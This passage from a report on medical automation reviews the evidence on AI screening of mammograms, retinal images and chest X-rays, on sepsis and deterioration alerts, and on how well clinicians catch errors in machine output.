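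If the connection fails, the remote surgeon, who knows the operation best, can no longer act. A surgeon beside the patient must take over, so she needs to have followed the operation on a screen. This happened in one of the five operations in *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system*, where the bedside surgeon completed a prostate removal under the agreed protocol, without complications from the change. Supporters of remote surgery hope it will help hospitals without specialists, but those hospitals may also lack someone who can finish the operation.

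### What adverse-event reports can show

The FDA collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices, including surgical robots. These reports can reveal unexpected faults, such as an instrument that breaks in a particular way. They are much less useful for calculating risk, because they rarely include the number of operations that went well. If reports double in a year, the robots may have become less reliable, or surgeons may have used them twice as often. Hospitals also leave many events unreported, and a report of bleeding may not show whether the robot, the surgeon or the patient's disease caused it.

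Surveys of staff have the same weakness. Among Ryan and colleagues' experts, 35 of 52 had experienced at least one emergency undocking, and together they recalled at least 68. In *Perceived learning curve of the nursing team using the da vinci XI*, 7 of 25 staff at a Brazilian hospital had experienced one, and the main causes were power failures and unstable systems. Neither survey measures the chance of an emergency undocking in a single operation. Several people may have remembered the same event, and Ryan's group recruited some of its experts through publications on surgical complications.

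Ryan and colleagues also cite a rate of about 1% for switching from robotic surgery to another method. At that rate, 3.15 million da Vinci procedures a year would involve about 31,500 switches, but surgeons make many of these for non-emergency reasons, such as scar tissue blocking the way.

Reports on autonomous robots will also need to record who was in control when something went wrong. The rabbit experiment did this. A person was controlling the robot remotely every time an instrument strained more than 5 millimetres away from its entry point in the abdominal wall. The distance never exceeded 0.84 millimetres under the model's control, but the model had control for only about 66 seconds across the three completed operations, which is too little to compare its safety with a surgeon's.

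## Software that reads tests and watches patients

Software that reads medical images has much stronger evidence than autonomous surgery, including a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women. It can act as a second reader alongside radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans. It can also sort images by risk so that some get more human attention, or report some images that no human reads. Other software monitors patients continuously and alerts staff to signs of trouble.

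### A second reader for mammograms

Many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently. In Germany, if either finds something suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague and recall the woman for more tests if the suspicion remains. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites where radiologists could choose to use a program called Vara.

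One of its functions is a "safety net". The radiologist first reads the mammogram without help. If she calls it normal but the software rates it highly suspicious, the software marks the area and prompts her to look again. Because she has already made her own reading, she is less likely to adopt the software's opinion without thinking. Radiologists saw this prompt 2,233 times and changed their minds 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 11 prompts. Eisemann and colleagues plan to use later diagnoses to find out how many of the 1,156 rejected prompts were also right.

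Software can also replace one of two human readers. In a Swedish study, one radiologist and an AI system together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did and recalled 4% fewer women.

### Sorting mammograms by risk

The largest randomised trial tested the second arrangement. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 Swedish women assigned to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

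The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose between screening rounds. This rate is a good test of sorting because it includes cancers in women with low scores too.

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

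The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so the AI arrangement narrowly met their limit. In interim results from the first 80,033 women, it also cut the number of readings by 44%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the detection rates at that stage as 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without.

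Some cancers found at screening would never have harmed the woman, so finding more is not always a benefit. In the German study, many of the extra cancers found were still confined to the milk ducts, and detection of these rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The Swedish result is more reassuring because the share found at screening rose for invasive cancers but not for those confined to the ducts.

*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* gives a rough idea of how many cancers would be missed if one radiologist instead of two read the mammograms of women with low scores. It used past mammograms that two radiologists had read. Of the 949 cancers found at screening, 69 had a score below 10, and for 21 of those, only one of the two radiologists had picked out the cancer. A single reader would have missed perhaps half of the 21, or about 1% of all the cancers found. Of the 305 interval cancers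 in the study, 60% also scored below 10. Sorting by score would have given these women one reader instead of two, but double reading hadn't caught their cancers either.

Updating the software can change which patients get a second reader. In the comparison of versions, a newer one gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for an older one, but did no better on interval cancers.

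### From a quick look to no look

A human reader examined every woman's mammograms in the Swedish trial. The German software came closer to removing the human reader, because it also tagged mammograms it classified as clearly normal. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds reading these, compared with 30 seconds for mammograms with neither a tag nor a prompt.

In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms that the software had tagged as normal, or about one in 7,700. In the control group, radiologists read without the software's support and found 25 cancers among the 107,164 mammograms it had classified as normal, or about one in 4,300. The tag may have made radiologists less careful, but the numbers are small, and the difference could also arise because radiologists chose when to use the software. Experiments with deliberately wrong AI advice test this effect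 more directly.

Eisemann and colleagues also modelled what would happen if nobody read the tagged mammograms. Reading work would fall by 56.7% and recalls by 15.0%. Detection would still be 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% when radiologists read everything, but 20 of the 1,679 cancers in the AI group would be missed. This is a strong case for automation, although the study was not randomised and the software's maker took part in it.

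### Eye screening without a human reader

American clinics already use software that reads medical images without needing a clinician to interpret them. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and regular photographs can reveal it before the patient loses sight. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR to detect it in adults with diabetes. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that three systems now have FDA clearance. In the 900-patient trial behind IDx-DR's authorisation, the software caught 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the rest.

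A specialist examines the patients whom the software refers and can catch false alarms, but no specialist checks the patients it clears before their next screening. That is tolerable if the disease progresses slowly and the patients come back. Some patients might also go unscreened without the software. In a randomised trial among young people with diabetes, everyone offered AI screening on the spot completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye clinic.

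England's programme uses up to three levels of human graders. To see whether software could replace the first level, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, ran eight commercial systems on 201,438 screening visits in London. People would still grade every case that the software flagged. Four of the systems show the range:

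| System | Missed disease that needed referral | Missed proliferative disease, the most advanced stage | Visits passed to a human grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 1.3% | 0.5% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 1.8% | 0.6% | 48.5% |
| Retmarker | 16.3% | 2.3% | 32.7% |
| MONA | 15.8% | 3.2% | 22.8% |

Much of this depends on where the maker sets the threshold for "normal". A cautious threshold misses few cases but saves little work. The eight systems flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of completely healthy patients. The quality of the software also matters, since EyeArt missed almost as few cases as NEC while flagging a third fewer visits.

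Whether the software missed more cases than people did depends on what counts as a human miss. First-level graders failed to mark 4.2% of proliferative cases for referral, and no system missed a larger share. But the graders overlooked retinopathy entirely in only 1.6% of these cases, and noticing any is enough to send the images to a more senior grader. Five of the eight systems missed more than 1.6%. The 1.6% figure is the fairer comparison, because a positive result from the software also means only that it detected some retinopathy or could not assess the image.

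According to a calculation in Retinal Physician, the "best-performing" system would remove 77% of England's visits from the queue for human grading. That figure matches MONA's. MONA caught 84.2% of the disease that needed referral, slightly below the 85% that England requires of its human graders. A health service choosing on workload alone would therefore pick a system that fails its standard. However, most of the missed cases were mild disease near the centre of the retina, and few needed urgent treatment.

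Scotland has used automated sorting since 2011, but few other national programmes have followed. In an earlier English evaluation, people rechecked a random 10% of the cases the software had cleared. Sampled review has the same limits here as it does for prescription renewals.

### Chest X-rays with nothing to report

Reading chest X-rays is harder to automate because they can show dozens of different diseases. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has European approval to report X-rays on its own when they show no abnormality. Britain does not allow this because its radiation rules require a human to sign each report, as Nash, Vaz and colleagues explain in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026). They also cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

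*Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024) tested several thresholds on X-rays from 1,961 Danish patients. Specialists had judged 1,231 of them abnormal and 730 unremarkable.

| Share of abnormal X-rays caught | Unremarkable X-rays cleared | Abnormal X-rays missed |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 | About 1 |
| 99.0% | 344 | About 12 |
| 98.0% | 385 | About 25 |

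Moving from the first threshold to the second clears 165 more X-rays but adds about 11 misses. Moving from the second to the third clears only 41 more and adds about 12 misses.

Software that misses as many abnormal X-rays as radiologists do can still make worse mistakes. When the Danish researchers set the software to match the radiologists' miss rate of about 13%, 27 of its misses were critical, compared with 14 in the radiologists' reports. The software had to catch at least 95.4% of abnormal X-rays to match the radiologists on critical misses.

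*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, in which a different product ran at five British hospital sites for a year without affecting care. The software called 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays normal, and experts found 31 clinically significant misses among these. The researchers give the miss rate as 0.05% of all the X-rays. But only the X-rays called normal would go unread by a radiologist, and among those the rate is 0.25%, or one in 400.

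A low error rate among the X-rays that software clears as normal can hide a high miss rate among abnormal ones. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies, including one from India in which the software classified 99.8% of about a million X-rays as normal. It missed 1,011 of the 3,033 abnormal X-rays, or a third, yet 99.9% of those it cleared were normal because disease was so rare. The reviewers conclude that such systems are ready for clinical use. That seems too confident, since only two of the 11 studies were prospective and the best result came from the reviewers' own earlier work.

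There is also no agreed definition of "normal". Nash and colleagues point out that old scarring may be unremarkable in an elderly patient with lung disease but not in a young patient. A radiologist also considers why the doctor ordered the X-ray. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear, but software that reads only the image lacks the information to suggest one.

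### What a low score costs the patient

Software that sorts X-rays by urgency changes how long patients wait for a report, even if a radiologist eventually reads every image. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can assist in triaging abnormal chest x-rays* describes a British simulation in which sorting cut the average wait for a report on a critical X-ray from 11.2 days to 2.7. The wait for X-rays labelled normal rose from 7.5 days to 13, so a patient whose tumour the software missed would wait longer than if the hospital had no software. This risk is much smaller at a Singapore clinic described in *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences*, because radiologists report the "abnormal" X-rays the same day and the "normal" ones by the next.

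Sorting also makes mistakes harder to detect. When two radiologists read the same image, a disagreement between them signals a possible error, but a cancer missed in an image nobody reads is found only if the patient falls ill and someone looks back at it. The rate of misses among cleared cases is the most important figure for patients, but as with the phone calls at Duke Cancer Institute, a hospital can measure it only by having people check some of those cases.

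### Why most sepsis alerts are false

Patient-monitoring software repeatedly calculates an inpatient's risk score from vital signs, laboratory results and notes. In the interview *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, illustrates the appeal with a patient whose heart rate climbs from 87 to 92, 107 and then 125 over six hours. A simple alarm may sound only at 125, but a model can respond to the trend and combine it with a borderline fever and an old wound infection.

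Screening is difficult because few patients have the condition at any one time. Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have sepsis. The software catches 80% of the sepsis cases and raises no alarm for 90% of the other patients.

- Of the 20 patients with sepsis, 16 trigger an alert and 4 do not.
- Of the 980 without it, 98 trigger a false alert.

Staff receive 114 alerts, of which 16, or about one in seven, are true. If the same software screened an emergency ward where 10% of patients had sepsis, nearly half of its alerts would be true. Accuracy figures from one ward are therefore a poor guide to how useful the alerts will be on another. Repeated scoring makes the problem worse because each new score can trigger another false alarm.

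### Alert fatigue

Staff often override drug warnings as well as infusion pump alerts. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug warnings.

As with the pumps, many of these overrides may have been correct, so changes in clinicians' behaviour as alerts accumulate are better evidence of fatigue. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) found that primary care clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a visit. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital for *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*. On the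 ward, 99% of the monitor alarms needed no action, and nurses responded more slowly when they had heard more such alarms in the previous two hours.

### Two sepsis alerts

Epic, an electronic health record company, supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a sepsis model before outside researchers had published much about its accuracy. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan for *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). The model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

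A second Michigan study suggests that some of the correct alerts were of little use. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found that Epic's model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time when they counted scores from the whole stay. When they counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test for infection, the figure fell to 53%, barely better than chance. The model was partly detecting that doctors already suspected an infection. Epic has since revised the model.

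Johns Hopkins developed a different system, TREWS. In *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis*, Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time.

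TREWS was more accurate, catching 82% of sepsis cases in a companion study by the same group. It also required more work from clinicians, who had to open an alert, review the signs behind it and either confirm or dismiss sepsis. Confirming sepsis led straight to the treatment steps. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those.

The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because the Michigan researchers measured how well software predicted sepsis, while the Hopkins researchers compared death rates among patients who had all been flagged correctly. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts sooner for patients with more obvious sepsis, or on shifts with more staff, and either could help explain the lower death rate. Some of the Hopkins researchers also had a financial interest in the company that sells TREWS. The Hopkins study is good evidence that clinicians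 will respond to a well-designed alert, but weaker evidence that the alert saved lives.

### Cameras and remote nurses

Staff have less time to prevent a fall than to treat sepsis. A camera system can alert a nurse when a patient sits up or moves to the edge of the bed. In some hospitals, a remote worker watches many rooms on a screen and can ask a patient through a loudspeaker to wait for help.

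Older bed alarms show why detection alone may not be enough to prevent falls. Shorr, Chandler and colleagues (2012) randomised 16 hospital units in *Effects of an Intervention to Increase Bed Alarm Use to Prevent Falls in Hospitalized Patients*. The units encouraged to use alarms used far more of them but had no fewer falls. A nurse who hears an alarm when the patient is already standing has little chance of arriving in time. A camera could give an earlier warning, and a voice can reach the patient at once, but earlier warnings also produce more false alarms, such as when a patient is only reaching for a glass of water.

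"Virtual nurses" are registered nurses who work by video from another room or another city. They typically take admission histories, explain discharge instructions and answer patients' questions. They can also filter alerts. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, uses software that estimates which ward patients are likely to deteriorate within 12 hours. Its alerts go first to remote nurses, who review the patient's record and call the hospital's rapid response nurse if they are concerned, so bedside staff don't have to deal with every false alarm.

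*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) studied this arrangement as Kaiser introduced it at 19 hospitals in turn. At hospitals that had the system, patients who crossed the alert threshold were 16% less likely to die within 30 days than similar patients at hospitals still waiting for it. This is a fairer comparison than the one for TREWS, because it doesn't depend on how quickly staff responded. But Kaiser introduced the software, the remote nurses and the response procedure together, so the study can't show how much each contributed.

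## What clinicians catch and miss when they check machine output

Clinicians often follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, even if they are experienced or have been trained in the limits of AI. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers plant errors in the machine's output and count how many the clinicians catch. These experiments cover both forms of automation bias: accepting a wrong output and missing what the machine didn't flag. Clinicians also reject correct advice, and in some experiments the AI scored higher alone than clinicians did with its help.

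### Accepting a wrong output

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The first 10 suggested ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

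*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a similar test, in which nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI marked a harmless variation in an artery as an aneurysm, a bulge that can burst.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, with a correct suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, with a wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated normal, without AI | The same scans rated normal, with a false AI finding |
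|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies. The false aneurysms made no difference to the most experienced readers' results, although there were only 30 readings per group. But even very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Dratsch's radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the study can't show how they would have done alone. Part of the gap between their results with correct and wrong suggestions may come from correct suggestions raising their scores.

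Developers often add explanations to help clinicians spot such errors. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a test of this by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), who gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3.

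Some of the clinicians also saw images highlighting what the model had relied on. These images sometimes showed that the model was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. With the biased model, these clinicians' accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, which was not significantly better than the result without explanations.

*Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that explanations may fail because many are approximations that software calculates after the prediction, and because two methods can explain the same prediction in contradictory ways. A persuasive explanation could raise a clinician's trust without helping her tell a right answer from a wrong one. Explanations may also add little when the advice is correct. In a study described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy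 on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

Chatbots may be even more convincing because they give their diagnoses and reasons in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

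The physicians with faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, they lowered scores on those cases by an average of about 28 points. Using the chatbot was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician. The course didn't prevent the problem, but the trial included no untrained physicians, so it doesn't show whether the course reduced it.

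Clinicians may follow bad advice from a colleague as readily as bad advice from a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

A clinician and a machine can also make the same mistake independently, because a difficult case may mislead both. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The AI produced suggestions every time, but the physicians saw them in only some of the consultations, chosen at random. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of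 the time if they couldn't.

These figures suggest that most of the agreement would have happened anyway. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could be anywhere from zero to large. Physicians did better overall with the AI, including the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it, though they had no reference materials in either condition. The researchers' affiliations include the company that makes the system.

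### Missing what the machine did not flag

*Augmentation or erosion?* also describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but the result suggests that readers may assume an image is clear when the AI hasn't marked it.

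When the AI marks something falsely, the reader has a specific place to check, but to catch a cancer the AI missed, she has to search the whole image as carefully as she would without it, which uses up the time the AI was supposed to save. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut the average reading time from 21 seconds to 13. Specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) rose by 28%, but cancer detection fell by 7%.

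In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, the AI was wrong in 12% of cases, and readers went along with 70% of its misses and 76% of its false alarms. They still did much better with the AI overall, and agreement between readers rose from 26% to 72%. That agreement may be less reassuring than usual because readers who follow the same software can share its mistakes. A second reader using the software may thus offer less protection than one working without it.

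An AI can give less bad advice by withholding predictions when it is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found that it reduced the harm overall but led to more missed cases. Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as reassurance, when it actually meant that the case was difficult.

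### What makes reviewers more or less careful

The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people check automated output less carefully. AHRQ links time pressure to automation bias, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, cites some experiments in which people relied on automation more when they were short of time and others in which they relied on it less. It also cites evidence that people with less confidence in their own ability seek more advice.

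The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The task was not medical, but the finding is relevant to a doctor who can sign a note with one click but would have to retype a paragraph to correct it.

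Whether a clinician reads the AI's answer before or after forming her own might also matter, because reading it first may shape her answer, an effect called anchoring. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 American physicians, who worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own answers first and then revised them scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, the physicians who saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9 points better on final diagnoses and next steps.

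This may be partly because the AI's second opinion was not independent. Physicians who went first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI had apparently anchored on the physician's diagnoses. The trial shows that asking the clinician to answer first is not enough to keep the two opinions independent if the software receives her answer. It can't show which order is better for catching errors, because Everett and colleagues didn't plant any in the AI's advice.

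Showing clinicians how reliable the advice is can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 72 physicians with AI training received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

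The trial tested the benchmark figure and the individual ratings together, so it is unclear which helped. The ratings can warn only of errors that the other models detect. If all three models shared ChatGPT's mistake, a green light could make the physician more confident in a wrong answer.

Clinicians may also miss more errors when errors are rare, since AHRQ warns that people monitor highly reliable systems poorly. The breast-screening study that measured reading times offers some related evidence, because its test set contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does. Even without AI, its radiologists caught many more cancers than the original screening had, but they also raised many more false alarms. People seem to search harder and flag more when they expect to find something.

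### Rejected advice and AI working alone

Clinicians already reject some correct advice from AI, so teaching them to distrust it is not a complete answer. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) measured how often physicians accepted wrong advice and rejected correct advice from a reasoning model and from an agent that used tools in ways physicians could verify.

| | Reasoning model | Agent |
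|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs that physicians trusted | 27.4% | 23.9% |
| Correct outputs that physicians distrusted | 52.9% | 4.6% |

The agent and the reasoning model differed mainly in how many of their correct answers physicians rejected. Physicians trusted wrong answers from the agent almost as often as wrong answers from the reasoning model. The counts of rejected answers were small (37 and 5), but the pattern suggests that showing the work may lead physicians to accept more good advice without helping them much to spot bad advice.

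Scepticism about AI can also help clinicians catch its errors. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, human readers gave a second opinion on mammograms after a first opinion from either an AI system or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the error was the AI's. But the second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Final accuracy was lower with the AI (80.8%) than with a human first reader (85.0%) because the AI's threshold produced too many false alarms.

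AI sometimes does better alone than physicians do with its help. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 physicians on complex written cases. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, physicians who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This may be partly because physicians dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or because they wrote poor prompts, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

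Everett and colleagues used the same cases with a system that compared the physician's reasoning with its own and pointed out disagreements. The two groups of physicians who used it scored 85% and 82%, compared with 75% for physicians using conventional resources. Neither score differed significantly from the AI's own average of 87%. A better way of working together can therefore close much of the gap between physicians and the AI. But when physicians answered first and then consulted the AI, their scores for final diagnoses and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

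The claim that clinicians do better with AI support than without it is better supported than the claim that people and AI together outperform either alone. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI report findings*, AI support changed radiologists' diagnoses in 128 of 500 cases, 104 times for the better and 24 times for the worse. *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Olawade, Plabon and colleagues, 2026), a literature review, concludes that the combination outperforms either alone. That conclusion is too general, because the review doesn't pool any data and Goh and colleagues' result is a clear exception.

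Some of these differences may come from the type of task. A radiologist can quickly check a mark on an image by looking at the spot, but a physician checking a proposed diagnosis in a complex case may have to think almost as much as she would to reach her own. *Augmentation or erosion?* offers this as a hypothesis, since the trials didn't test it.

### How many errors get through

The number of errors that get past a reviewer depends on how many the machine makes and what share the reviewer misses:

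errors that get through = errors in the output × share missed

If the graded notes were typical, 53 in every 1,000 draft visit notes at UC Davis would contain a serious error. In Biro and colleagues' experiment, physicians missed about two thirds of the faulty replies to patients. At that rate, about 35 of the 53 notes would still contain a serious error after review. This is an illustration, not an estimate of the number of errors in signed notes, because the two figures come from different tasks.

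The formula also helps to show that complacency does the most damage where checking used to work well. Suppose a better machine makes only 20 serious errors per 1,000 notes, and clinicians stop checking. All 20 errors get through, which is still fewer than the original 35. But if clinicians had previously missed only a fifth of the original 53 errors, about 11 would have got through. For them, switching to the better machine and no longer checking would nearly double the number of errors that reach the record.

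A reviewer can also introduce errors by changing something that was correct. In the original example, she catches about 18 of the 53 errors. If she also spoils 1% of the 947 sound notes, she adds about 9 errors, so her review leaves about 9 fewer faulty notes per 1,000. If she spoils 2%, she adds about 19 and does slightly more harm than good.

A hospital should therefore remove a reviewer only if she introduces at least as much harm as she prevents, or if the benefit is too small to justify her time. The amount of harm matters more than the number of errors, so a reviewer who introduces ten harmless errors but catches one fatal dose is well worth keeping.

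GPT-4's higher score alone doesn't settle whether clinics should remove the physician. Someone had already questioned and examined the patients in Goh and colleagues' cases and written down the relevant findings. In a clinic, the AI may depend on the physician for that information, so removing her could make its advice worse. The average score also doesn't show whether the AI's few mistakes were minor or dangerous, or whether a physician would have caught the dangerous ones.

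But the results suggest that adding a clinician doesn't always make a machine safer. The case for dropping some human checks can be strong when software does a narrow task and researchers can follow up its mistakes, as with the mammograms that the German screening software tagged as normal. A hospital can test whether a reviewer improves safety for its own task by comparing the errors that remain with and without the reviewer.

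### Evidence from working clinics

Experiments are better at showing what affects clinicians' checking than at predicting how many errors they will miss in a real clinic. The results could overstate that number, since participants can't harm anyone and usually can't question or examine the patient. They could also understate it, since people who know that researchers are watching may take more care. Frequent errors may also put participants on guard, and 30% of the suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' test set were wrong. Clinicians at work also face interruptions, long lists of patients and months of advice that mostly turns out to be right.

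There is less evidence from real care, because researchers can't safely plant errors in advice about real patients, but they can look for signs that clinicians are copying the AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot helped some physicians by preparing patients' visits. A computer program did little better than chance at telling these physicians' notes from those of physicians without the chatbot. Diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly either. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what the physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

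In a large field trial, clinicians ignored good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. The trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without an AI assistant. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The assistant, which used GPT-4o, read what the officer entered in the patient's record and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red meaning a critical concern. The officer could follow or ignore the advice.

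Six family physicians later reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573, and not at all in 232. The reviewers considered the officers' decisions unjustified in 716 cases. Only 82 alerts had advice rated neutral or worse, so at least 634 of those decisions involved sound advice.

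Among the 9,691 patients enrolled, treatment failed about as often with the assistant (2.2%) as without it (2.0%). After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The result is therefore compatible with a modest benefit, which might have been larger if the officers had followed more of the sound advice. The reviewers' assessment of the officers is less certain than it appears from the numbers, because the reviewers had seen the AI's advice, which could have influenced their judgement, and because the officers, unlike the reviewers, had seen the patients.

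## What supervising machines does to clinicians' workload and skills

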